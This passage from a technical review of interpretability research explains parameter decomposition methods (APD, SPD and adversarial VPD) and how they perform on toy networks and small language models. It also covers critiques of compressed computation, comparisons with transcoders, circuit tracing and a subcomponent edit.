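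*Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to connect changes in the data to changes in a network's structure. The susceptibilities for individual tokens give the effect of any small shift in the data. Like a gradient, this is a linear approximation, so it may not hold for large shifts.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a problem with the sampling in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With settings tight enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little beyond the assumptions built into the sampler. This makes Baker and colleagues' method harder to scale up, though it doesn't show that their much smaller model had the same problem.

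Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed the same, and compared the local shape of the loss with the effects of ablation. They used a task of closing nested brackets, for which they had already used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit. They measured the total curvature of each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 points in training. Changes in curvature from one point to the next correlated with changes in the effect of ablation, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this agreement came from a trend across the whole model, so total curvature is a weaker guide to any particular head.

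They also measured the extra curvature that appears when two components change together. This curvature tracked how much the effect of removing both differed from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Such measurements could help with mechanisms that back each other up, where removing either one alone may change nothing.

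## Learning parts that sum to the weights in small test networks

Directions found from gradients don't necessarily sum to a network's weights, and gradients can give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a part. Another approach starts with random vectors in weight space and trains them by gradient descent until they sum to the network's weights and each input needs only a few of them. The original network stays fixed.

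The first method of this kind was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), for which Braun and colleagues formulated the criteria of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. They use the example of the fact that the sky is blue. A network might store this fact in a few neurons in the third layer and a few in the seventh, all of which also do other work. APD can still give the fact a single component, because every component has an entry for every weight in the network. The fact's component would have nonzero entries in both layers, and other components would make up the rest of those neurons' weights. Researchers don't have to know about the fact or the neurons in advance, because training has to find the component from the difference between inputs that need it, such as "The sky is", and inputs that don't, such as a recipe.

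### How APD trains its components

Each round of training has two steps:

1. **Attribution.** Run the original network on an input and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights. The dot product of this gradient with a component estimates how much the output would change without that component. Combining the estimates for all outputs gives the component's attribution.
2. **Top-k selection.** Keep the k components with the largest attributions, add them up, and run the network again with this sum as its weights.

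In practice, Braun and colleagues fix the number of selected components for a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more than others. Gradient descent then adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

- faithfulness loss = average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all components
- minimality loss = difference between the original output and the output of the selected components
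- simplicity loss = sum of σᵖ over all singular values σ of the selected components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1

The simplicity loss is used as a substitute for rank, which changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. In some experiments, the minimality loss also compares activations inside the network, because the components might otherwise produce the same output through a different computation.

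The matrix W from the two-mechanism example shows how the losses work together. Suppose k is 1 and the input is (0.8, −0.6), which W maps to (0.566, 0.566). If the components are the two neurons, keeping one gives only half of the output, so the minimality loss is high. If a single component holds the whole matrix, the output is right, but with p = 0.5 the simplicity loss is √1.26 + √0.63 = 1.92. If the components are the two mechanisms, the output is also right and the simplicity loss is only 1, because each mechanism has one nonzero singular value, equal to 1.

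### Three test networks

Nobody knows the true parts of a language model, so Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they thought they could tell what the parts should be.

The first network stores more features than it has dimensions, like the earlier layer that holds three topics in two numbers. It compresses its inputs with a matrix W, expands them with the transpose of W, and is trained to reproduce them. Only a few inputs are nonzero at a time. As in that layer, the expected parts are the columns of W, one for each feature. In a version with 5 features in 2 dimensions, the components pointed almost exactly along the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the average was 0.996. Singular value decomposition could have returned at most 2 parts for the smaller version and 10 for the larger. However, the components were only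 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively, and the smaller version gave good results only after the researchers changed how they computed attributions.

The second network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each. For example, it should turn 0.5 into 1 and leave −0.5 unchanged. Each number enters a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions along its own fixed, random direction. The stream carries x to the output, so the layer of neurons only has to add ReLU(x). That layer has 50 neurons for the 100 ReLUs. The trained network used several neurons for each ReLU, and its loss was lower than it would be if each neuron computed one ReLU perfectly and the other 50 ReLUs were ignored. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation".

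APD started with 130 components because some usually "die" during training, meaning that no input activates them. It found one component for each of the 100 functions. As a check, half of all components were removed at random. The output hardly changed if the components for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply if they were removed. Some components also contributed to a second function, so removing them did more damage than it should have.

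The third network does the same task, but its 50 neurons are split between two layers. Given 200 components, APD again found parts that match single functions, each using neurons in both layers. The blue sky example would need the same structure, though the task here is much simpler. The results had more flaws than with one layer, and more of the components covered two functions.

### Whether 50 neurons computed 100 functions

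Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the compressed-computation network was not performing more nonlinear operations than its layer has neurons. The result on this network had seemed the most important of the three because it suggested that APD could separate more such operations than a layer has neurons.

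Their explanation starts with the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly so, and typically have a dot product of around 0.03 in size. A little of each input therefore leaks into every other output. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting this leakage as well as by computing ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues show that the original network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons with the target

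y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes how the inputs are mixed.

The extra term can make the task easier, as a small linear case shows. Suppose a layer with one neuron and no ReLU has to halve two inputs. The target matrix [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] stretches every direction by 0.5. The neuron can only produce a rank-one matrix, so it has to leave one direction out. Mixing could change the target to [[0.5, 0.2], [0.2, 0.5]], which stretches (1, 1) by 0.7 and (1, −1) by 0.3. The neuron can still reproduce only one direction, but if it reproduces (1, 1), the remaining squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09 because the direction it leaves out is stretched less.

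The experiments fit this account. Without mixing, the obvious solution has a loss of 0.0833 per feature, because it ignores half of the functions and ReLU(x)² averages 1/6 for each ignored one. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat this loss. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the mixing grew stronger, up to a point, and then rose again. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing, its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions that M amplifies most. The explanation is still incomplete, since a network they constructed from M alone beat the obvious solution but did not match the trained network.

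The critique concerns what the test network does, and part of APD's result still holds. The matrix that feeds the 50 neurons has a rank of at most 50, so finding 100 parts in it still shows that APD can separate overlapping parts, as it did in the first test. However, the result is no longer evidence that APD can separate more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. The correct decomposition is also less certain than it seemed, because Braun and colleagues checked each component against a single function, while the network was partly correcting for the mixing. They had chosen the separate term "compressed computation" because they already suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes more generally that beating a baseline loss is not enough without checking the mechanism.

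Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, made a better test network by removing the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network could either get one of two outputs right and the other wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.7. The average squared errors are nearly the same, at 0.5 and 0.49, but the average fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.24, so the fourth-power loss strongly favours spreading the error.

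Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network learned only half of the 100 functions when trained with the squared error. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 that of the obvious solution. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When they moved one function's activations onto another function's neurons, the network's strongest output was always the second function's. They plan to test APD and its successor on this network but have not yet reported results.

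### Why APD did not scale

Memory was the most obvious obstacle. The two matrices that APD decomposed in the compressed-computation network have 50,000 weights each. Every component has an entry for all 100,000 weights, so 130 components require 13 million numbers. A larger network would have more weights and probably more mechanisms, which would require more components. If the number of components grew in proportion to the number of weights, memory use would grow with the square of the network's size.

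APD was also very sensitive to its settings, above all to k, which researchers have to choose before they know how many mechanisms an input uses. If k is too small, components have to combine several mechanisms to reproduce the output, and if it is too large, training can spread one mechanism over several components. Both can happen in a single run because the number of active features varies from batch to batch while the number of selected components stays fixed. Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning even though they knew which parts to look for, and with a language model nobody would have a known answer to check the settings against.

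The attributions were unreliable because they came from gradients. A gradient can be close to zero for a mechanism on which the prediction depends entirely, as in the earlier example of a near-certain "yes". If a misleading gradient puts the wrong component in the top k, APD trains that component to reproduce the output and doesn't train the right one to do so for that input.

The simplicity loss also decreases when a component shrinks, not only when its rank falls. Halving a singular value of 1 lowers its contribution at p = 0.5 from 1 to 0.71. When the correct components shrink, they no longer add up to the original weights, and other components must make up the difference. This probably contributed to the lengths of about 90% in the first test. The loss also adds up ranks layer by layer, so a mechanism that spans several layers can have a higher loss than an equivalent one in a single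 layer.

### Replacing attributions with random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) kept the aim of APD but changed most of the procedure. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so SPD can still find overlapping parts. In the compressed-computation network, a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers (50 for its direction on the neurons' side and 1,000 for its direction in the stream), while a full APD component takes 100,000. Since a subcomponent can't have a rank above one, SPD needs no simplicity loss, and training doesn't push the subcomponents to shrink.

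SPD replaces attributions and a fixed k with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Removing a subcomponent wholly or partly should not change the output if its g is 0, but the subcomponent has to stay as it is if its g is 1. Measuring g directly would mean trying every combination of removals on every input, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict it. This network receives a single number, which measures how far the layer's input points along the direction that the subcomponent reads.

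SPD then tests the predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask,

mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always has a mask of 1. With g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.8, and with g = 0 it can be anything from 0 to 1. The masked subcomponents should produce the same output as the original network.

Removing random fractions of the unneeded subcomponents is a stricter test than deleting them all together. Suppose the correct output is 2, and training has produced two useless subcomponents that contribute 5 and −5. Deleting both leaves the output at 2, so a test that only removed them together would not detect a problem. With random masks of 0.9 and 0.2, they contribute 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, and the output becomes 5.5. Training therefore has to get rid of the pair or mark both as important. SPD uses random masks to enforce the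 earlier requirement that the unused parts can be removed in any combination.

The training loss has four terms. The first is the faithfulness loss from APD. The second compares the outputs of the masked and original networks, and the third does the same while masking only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. Setting every importance to 1 would satisfy these three terms, because then nothing would be removed. The fourth term therefore raises each importance to a power and adds up the results, so training keeps an importance high only if lowering it would damage the output. This term also discourages splitting a needed subcomponent in two, because both halves would then need an importance of 1.

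SPD thus relies on the measured effects of ablation instead of an estimate based on slopes. It also makes training more stable. In APD, a component outside the top k isn't used in the second run, so training can't use that run's errors to correct it. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 usually has a mask above 0, so training can correct it if it was wrongly marked as unneeded. Researchers still have to set the weight of the importance term, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that SPD is much less sensitive to this setting than APD is to k.

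However, random masks make some combinations very unlikely. If an input doesn't need 100 of the subcomponents, the chance that all 100 masks fall below one half is about 1 in 10³⁰. A decomposition could fail on such combinations without any of them coming up in training. This is one reason a later method, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), uses adversarial ablation.

### What SPD recovered

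Bushnaq and colleagues repeated all of the APD tests and added harder versions. One of these places an identity matrix, which passes on its input unchanged, in the middle of the superposition network. The table compares the recovered parts with the columns of W. A perfect result is 1 on both measures.

| Test network | APD: cosine similarity | APD: relative length | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: relative length |
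|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with identity matrix | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, with identity matrix | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The identity matrix tests for a problem with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Given a larger dictionary, they tend to split their features into finer ones, even when the layer does something very simple. SPD cannot add parts as freely, because its parts have to sum to the original matrix. In the smaller network, it used five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix, and the rest had almost no weight.

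Those two subcomponents are parts of one mechanism. Nearly every input needs both, and many other pairs of rank-one matrices would also add up to the identity, so only their sum is meaningful. One therefore has to group subcomponents that are always active together before interpreting them. In these tests the right groups were obvious, but SPD has no procedure for finding them.

In the compressed-computation network, SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, with almost the same weights on each neuron as in the original. It split the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the stream into 50 subcomponents, which appeared to act together as one unit. APD had split that second matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poorly chosen k. SPD's decomposition reproduces the original computation more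 closely, which supports this view. But they did not know the correct answer for this matrix beforehand, so the test only compared the two methods with each other.

SPD had much the same problem as APD when the importance term was weighted too heavily, splitting the second matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function. When the term was weighted too lightly, several subcomponents of the first matrix responded to the same function. Researchers could at least detect when the weighting was too heavy, because the masked network then reproduced the output poorly. They could look for the same sign in a network whose parts are unknown.

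The network with two layers of 25 neurons gave similar results. SPD found subcomponents in both layers for each of the 100 functions, and the output matrices together formed one unit of rank 50. SPD also handled a version with 102 functions and three layers of 17 neurons, although APD had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. These multi-layer results depended on the random seed, and in the two-layer network the recovered weights were slightly too large, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain. Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so SPD does not find a mechanism that spans several layers as a single object. The researchers assembled these mechanisms from the subcomponents, which was easy because they knew which function each subcomponent should serve.

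The predictors may also be too simple for larger networks. Whether a network needs a subcomponent can depend on what other subcomponents or later layers are doing, but each predictor receives only its own subcomponent's input.

### First attempts on transformers

Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025) point out in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that this limitation matters more for text. In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the word "bank" occurs twice, and the second occurrence is probably more important for what follows "manager". A predictor that receives only the word's own activation might have to give both occurrences the same importance. Christensen and Riggs Smith therefore added a small attention layer so that the predictor can also use the other words and their positions.

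They first decomposed a transformer with two layers, each consisting of one attention head. The network receives a sequence of random tokens in which one special token occurs twice, first in the middle and again at the end. It has to predict the token that followed the first occurrence. This takes the same two steps as completing "Marie Curie". The first head marks the token after the special one, and the second head finds the marked token and copies it.

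Besides its query and key matrices, each head has a value matrix, which helps determine what information the head carries. SPD found one subcomponent in each of these six matrices except the second head's value matrix, which had 11. The subcomponents were active almost exclusively where the two steps require them. For example, the second head's query subcomponent was active at the last token and its key subcomponent at the token to be copied. Having 11 subcomponents in the second head's value matrix makes sense because the copied token can be any of 128, and a single direction probably could not distinguish them all.

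When only the subcomponents marked as important remained, the network's output barely changed (a KL-divergence of about 0.0001), as did the second head's attention pattern (0.002). The first head's attention pattern changed much more (0.385), so the decomposition could match the network's output without reproducing every intermediate step.

Christensen and Riggs Smith then turned to GPT-2-small, but used only two sentences that the model completes correctly: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Most of the model's weights are unnecessary for these sentences, so training could turn the spare subcomponents into a new circuit instead of finding the existing one. To prevent this, they replaced only a random selection of layers at a time. The subcomponents in those layers had to work with the original weights in the others.

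The two sentences together used 96 subcomponents, about 1% of the size of the full model. This figure somewhat understates how much of the model is used, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends to all tokens equally. In the first layer of neurons, two subcomponents were active only for parts of Kobe Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant") and one only for "Woods". Removing the weights along these directions from the original GPT-2-small made the correct sport much less likely for the matching athlete and had little effect on the other. For Bryant, removing both directions had the largest effect, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, whereas "Tiger" alone doesn't suggest golf.

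Of these experiments, this one came closest to the example of the blue sky, since a few directions in weight space seem to encode a fact in a real language model. Christensen and Riggs Smith suggest that the model may store some facts in its first layer. But earlier research found that one can edit a fact in a place where the model doesn't store it, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored.

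The directions might instead help the model recognise the athletes' names, a step it needs before it can recall anything about them. SPD was given only two sentences, both about sport, so nothing required it to separate a name from the fact attached to it. Christensen and Riggs Smith found that the edited model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", and they conclude that they had removed only the link from athlete to sport. However, the name is the model's output in that test, not its input, so the result would probably be the same if the edit had damaged name recognition. Prompting the edited model for Tiger Woods's birthplace would be a more direct test.

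## Decomposing a whole language model with adversarial ablation

Random ablation worked on test networks whose parts the researchers could largely predict, but it was inadequate for language models. When Bushnaq, Braun and their co-authors trained decompositions with random masks alone, they could find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal made the predictions worse than random guesses. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they introduce adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because they had already used APD. It keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importances, but during training it also searches for the removals that do the most damage. They used it to decompose all the attention and neuron weights of a small language model.

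### A lookup table that passes the easy tests

The specialist networks described earlier show how a decomposition can look good without explaining anything. In the extreme case, the decomposition is a lookup table with a separate component for every training example.

Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and its training examples are the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Give each example its own component equal to 2, and add a leftover component of −4. The four components sum to the network's weight of 2. For each example, its own component produces the right output, and the other three get an importance of 0.

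The same trick works on any network. Each component only has to give the right output for one example, so one could build it from a list of inputs and outputs without looking at the network's weights. The leftover then makes up the difference between the components' sum and those weights. Such a lookup table is faithful and uses only one simple part per input, but it doesn't show how the network computes its answers or what it would do with a new input.

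The table fails if some of the unused parts stay in place. If the part for the input 2 remains while the network processes the input 1, the weight is 4 and the output doubles from 2 to 4. A test that always removes all the unused parts would not detect this failure, so the unused parts have to be removable in every combination.

This requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose a network needs parts A and B to close a bracket, and parts B and C to choose a pronoun. If unneeded parts make no difference, A, B and C together must handle both inputs. Researchers could then keep merging explanations until they covered the whole network. In the lookup table, by contrast, merging the parts for two examples gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both.

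### Searching for the worst masks

VPD uses SPD's masks, g + (1 − g) × r, where g is a subcomponent's causal importance. SPD draws r at random between 0 and 1. VPD does so too, but it also runs a search for harmful values:

1. Run the original model on a batch of texts, then run it again with masked subcomponents, and measure the KL-divergence between the two sets of predictions.
2. Compute how this divergence changes with each r, and move every r a small step in the direction that increases it, without leaving the range from 0 to 1.
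3. After a few such steps, adjust the subcomponents and the predicted importances to reduce the divergence.

Since no mask can fall below g, the search can only interfere with what the predictor has marked as at least partly removable.

The two useless subcomponents in the earlier example contribute 5 and −5. Random masks shift the output by about 1.7 on average, whereas the adversarial search would keep one subcomponent and remove the other, shifting the output by 5. The gap widens with more subcomponents, because random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination.

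Starting a new search for every batch would take a lot of compute, so each search continues from the previous batch's values of r and takes three steps. Random masks have equal weight in the training loss, mainly because they keep training from stalling early.

A single transformer predicts the importances from the activations entering every decomposed matrix at every token, whereas each of SPD's predictors received just one number. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the decomposed model has. A predictor this powerful could make a poor set of parts look good by choosing exactly the right ones to keep for each token. The team notes that near-perfect scores would be trivial if training only required reproducing the output with the predictor's own selection. The random and adversarial masks guard against this by bringing back parts that the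 predictor left out.

SPD had allowed slightly negative masks, so the team also changed how training handles importances near zero. This change largely removed the false splitting that SPD showed when its importance term had too much weight.

### Frequent parts and leftover weights

Limiting each subcomponent to rank one doesn't guarantee that it implements only one mechanism. Suppose one mechanism reads direction a, another reads direction b, and both write direction u. Their sum reads a + b and writes u, so it also has rank one. If no input needs both mechanisms, SPD's importance term doesn't favor separating them, because each input needs one subcomponent either way.

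VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens that need a subcomponent. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on n tokens in a batch and 0 on the rest, the penalty is proportional to

n × log₂(1 + n)

A subcomponent needed on 62 tokens has a penalty of 62 × log₂(63), or about 371. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each needed on a different 31 of those tokens, lowers the total to 2 × 31 × log₂(32) = 310. If both were needed on all 62 tokens, splitting would double the penalty.

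The team justifies this by description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more predictions, so a description must specify that subcomponent more precisely, which takes more bits. However, they chose the exact form largely by trial and error. Some subcomponents also still seem to combine unrelated functions. One responds to female names and texts about women, but also to various other contexts, perhaps mostly scientific ones.

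The subcomponents don't have to add up exactly to the original weights. For each matrix, the Δ-component holds whatever is left:

Δ = original matrix − sum of its subcomponents

Including Δ makes the sum exact at every stage of training. But Δ can have any rank, so it could hide complicated computations. VPD fixes Δ's importance at 0, so the search can remove any fraction of it, and another loss term penalises its size.

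### What the decomposition contains

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They decomposed 24 matrices, six in each layer, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. Each token required an average of 205 live subcomponents, or 2.1% of them.

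The 24 matrices could have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so fewer than 10,000 rank-one parts may not account for everything in them. Anything left over would lie in the Δ-components and in subcomponents that the predictor almost never marks as needed. The live parts are unevenly distributed, with 3,709 in the first layer, 848 in the second and 3,472 in the last.

The team measured the loss on new text to see how much of the model's ability these parts preserve. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 3.02 to 4.9%.

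They also reported pretraining compute recovered, which is the fraction of the original model's training after which it had the same loss as the masked model. A value of 10% means the masked model predicts only as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. In the table, every row except the first leaves out the Δ-components.

| Weights in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered (%) |
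|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

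Compute recovered is a much harsher measure than the loss, because a model's loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. A rise of 0.13, from 2.71 to 2.84, cancels the benefit of nearly three quarters of the training. The parts marked as needed may therefore lack much of what the model learned late. The table also shows that adding random fractions of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84. Some of that improvement may come from training with such random masks, but those subcomponents are probably somewhat useful too.

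The team found only one other method with a comparable score, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovered 8% to 27% while replacing all the decomposed matrices at once, but GPT-4 is far larger, and the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

Each subcomponent still belongs to a single matrix. To find parts that span several matrices, the team added a grouping procedure, which SPD had lacked. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges groups as long as merging shortens the total description. The description length is calculated with Braun and colleagues' formula, log₂(C) + α × rank for every component in use, where each group counts as a component. One group contains subcomponents from the second and third layers, all needed mainly on opening angle brackets. However, the procedure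 only compares importances at the same token, so it would probably miss a mechanism whose query and key act on different tokens. The team rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are also meant to describe a layer's computation with a few active parts, so the team trained two kinds to compare with VPD. One imitates each layer of neurons separately, and the other has features that can write to several layers. When the team replaced the neuron layers in all four blocks at once, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This held whether they counted the parts in each module, the parts needed to rebuild each layer's output, or the total number of weights in the active parts.

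The test measured how well each method reproduced the model's final predictions. VPD had been trained to do this, but these transcoders had been trained to reproduce activations, so the team trained new transcoders on the final predictions. VPD's lead disappeared. With 16 active features per layer, transcoders that received the original model's activations during training raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

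That result depended on testing the transcoders under the same conditions as in training. When transcoders trained on clean activations received activations containing errors from earlier replacements, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with such errors did badly on clean activations. VPD's loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested.

The team concludes that these transcoders had learned to correct each other's particular errors, which is not part of the original computation. This seems right, but VPD is stable partly because its training masks random selections of matrices, which covers situations like those in all the tests. The comparison is good evidence that VPD depends less on one particular setup, but it doesn't show that VPD gives the most accurate short description.

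A language model also judged how coherent the parts were. It received several texts that activated the same part and one intruder that did not, and had to pick out the intruder. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained on activations and better than those trained on predictions. Without this cutoff, VPD scored much lower.

### More capacity without more parts

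Sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to divide their features more finely when they have a larger dictionary. This is called feature splitting, and the lookup table is its most extreme form. Feature splitting makes the number of parts depend on the size of the dictionary instead of on the network.

In principle, VPD's masks discourage splitting a mechanism into many specialised subcomponents. Suppose a mechanism needs two subcomponents, but training replaces them with 50, each aligned with a different common input. Keeping only the best match for an input would reproduce the output with one subcomponent instead of two. But the other 49 also overlap with that input, so when the masks restore some of them, the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction.

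The team tested this by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs. (This count is lower than 9,972 because it uses a different threshold, counting a subcomponent as live if it activates at least once per million tokens.) Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. In the transcoders, by contrast, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size.

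A second test compared the parts' output directions. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57.0% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. The VPD figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two VPD runs agree only partly on their directions, and a subcomponent with no match can't have several. The flat count of parts doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that something other than available capacity sets the number of parts, though not that every run finds the same ones.

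### One attention operation across several heads

Attention has been difficult for methods based on activations because several heads can share one operation. VPD treats attention matrices like any other weight matrix. A subcomponent of the query matrix reads one direction from the residual stream and writes to all six heads of a layer at once, so it isn't confined to a single head.

The second layer contains what researchers usually call a previous-token head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the token before the current one. In this layer, VPD found only 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent had the largest weights and were needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively.

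Queries and keys are both sums of what their subcomponents write, so the attention score in each head is a sum over pairs of subcomponents. Each pair contributes

(x · v) × (u · Ru′) × (v′ · y)

where x is the current token's activation and y the earlier token's. The query subcomponent reads v and writes u, and the key subcomponent reads v′ and writes u′. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, which is how this model keeps track of position.

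A small example shows how this can favour recent tokens regardless of what they mean. Suppose R turns a key by 60 degrees for each token of distance, the query is (1, 0) and the key is (0.5, −0.87). At a distance of one token, the key turns to (1, 0) and the dot product is 1. At two tokens it falls to 0.5, and at three to −0.5. (The actual model combines many rotations at different speeds.)

For the prominent pair, the middle term was largest at short distances in several heads, not only the previous-token head. Removing the pair's query subcomponent from the model sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on this attention. Subtracting only the pair's contribution from the scores had a similar effect on individual texts. Most of this operation therefore corresponds to two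 directions in weight space, even though it is spread across the heads.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. The two interact most strongly at longer distances and direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Each operation here is performed by a pair of subcomponents, and a single subcomponent can take part in several operations.

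A third case shows why VPD distinguishes a subcomponent's activation from its importance. One query subcomponent activates on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", because otherwise it has no matching key. The resulting detector for phrases such as "it is" and "there are" is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

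### Circuits that only look complete

The team also used the subcomponents to trace individual predictions. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set with which the model still predicted "her".

When they removed everything outside the selection, six subcomponents were enough and raised the probability to 0.895. These subcomponents form two understandable paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes object pronouns more likely.

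However, when the search could bring back parts outside the selection, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A selection trained to withstand the search contained 150 subcomponents. It included nearly all the main parts of the two paths, but also many that seem to suppress other predictions. The search could still lower the probability to 0.443. The team has not worked out what all 150 do.

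The search can easily exploit accidental interference in a single sentence, so the team let it choose masks only for subcomponents that the predictor had marked as needed somewhere in that sentence. The gap between six and 150 still matters beyond VPD, because researchers often look for circuits by removing everything else and checking that the model still gives the same answer. A forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that this result casts doubt on whether such circuits reflect the original computation.

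A second prompt contained an opening angle bracket that the model had to close. In the original model, removing the second layer's attention output at the last token lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When the same output was removed from the selected circuit, with everything outside the circuit also removed, the probability stayed at almost 1. Anyone who tested only the isolated circuit would have concluded that this attention layer was irrelevant.

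### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent does one job, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. The team looked for subcomponents that activate on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They found several in the third layer. In one of them, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one that makes the token "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

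For comparison, they trained LoRA updates of the same matrix to predict "o" in these places and leave the surrounding tokens alone. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the manual edit but did worse on general text. With 947 examples, it outperformed the manual edit on both. In its *Paper Summary*, Goodfire, the company where four of the authors work, describes the edit's side effects as similarly low to fine-tuning's but concedes that a gap remains.

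The team chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it, so the result shows what is possible in a favourable case. This was the first editing method they tried, and another layer between the edited matrix and the output may have caused some of the side effects. The edit needed no further training, but it required decomposing the whole model first. Its main advantage over LoRA is that researchers can say in advance what the change should do and why.

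### How much robustness is enough

VPD's main weakness appears when the search for harmful masks runs longer than it did in training. The team measured the average KL-divergence from the original model's predictions after different numbers of search steps:

| Search steps | KL-divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model chooses among 50,277 tokens, so assigning them equal probability would give a divergence of at most ln(50,277), or about 10.8. After 160 search steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher, even though the search interfered only with parts that the predictor had marked as removable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore says the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination is only partly met.

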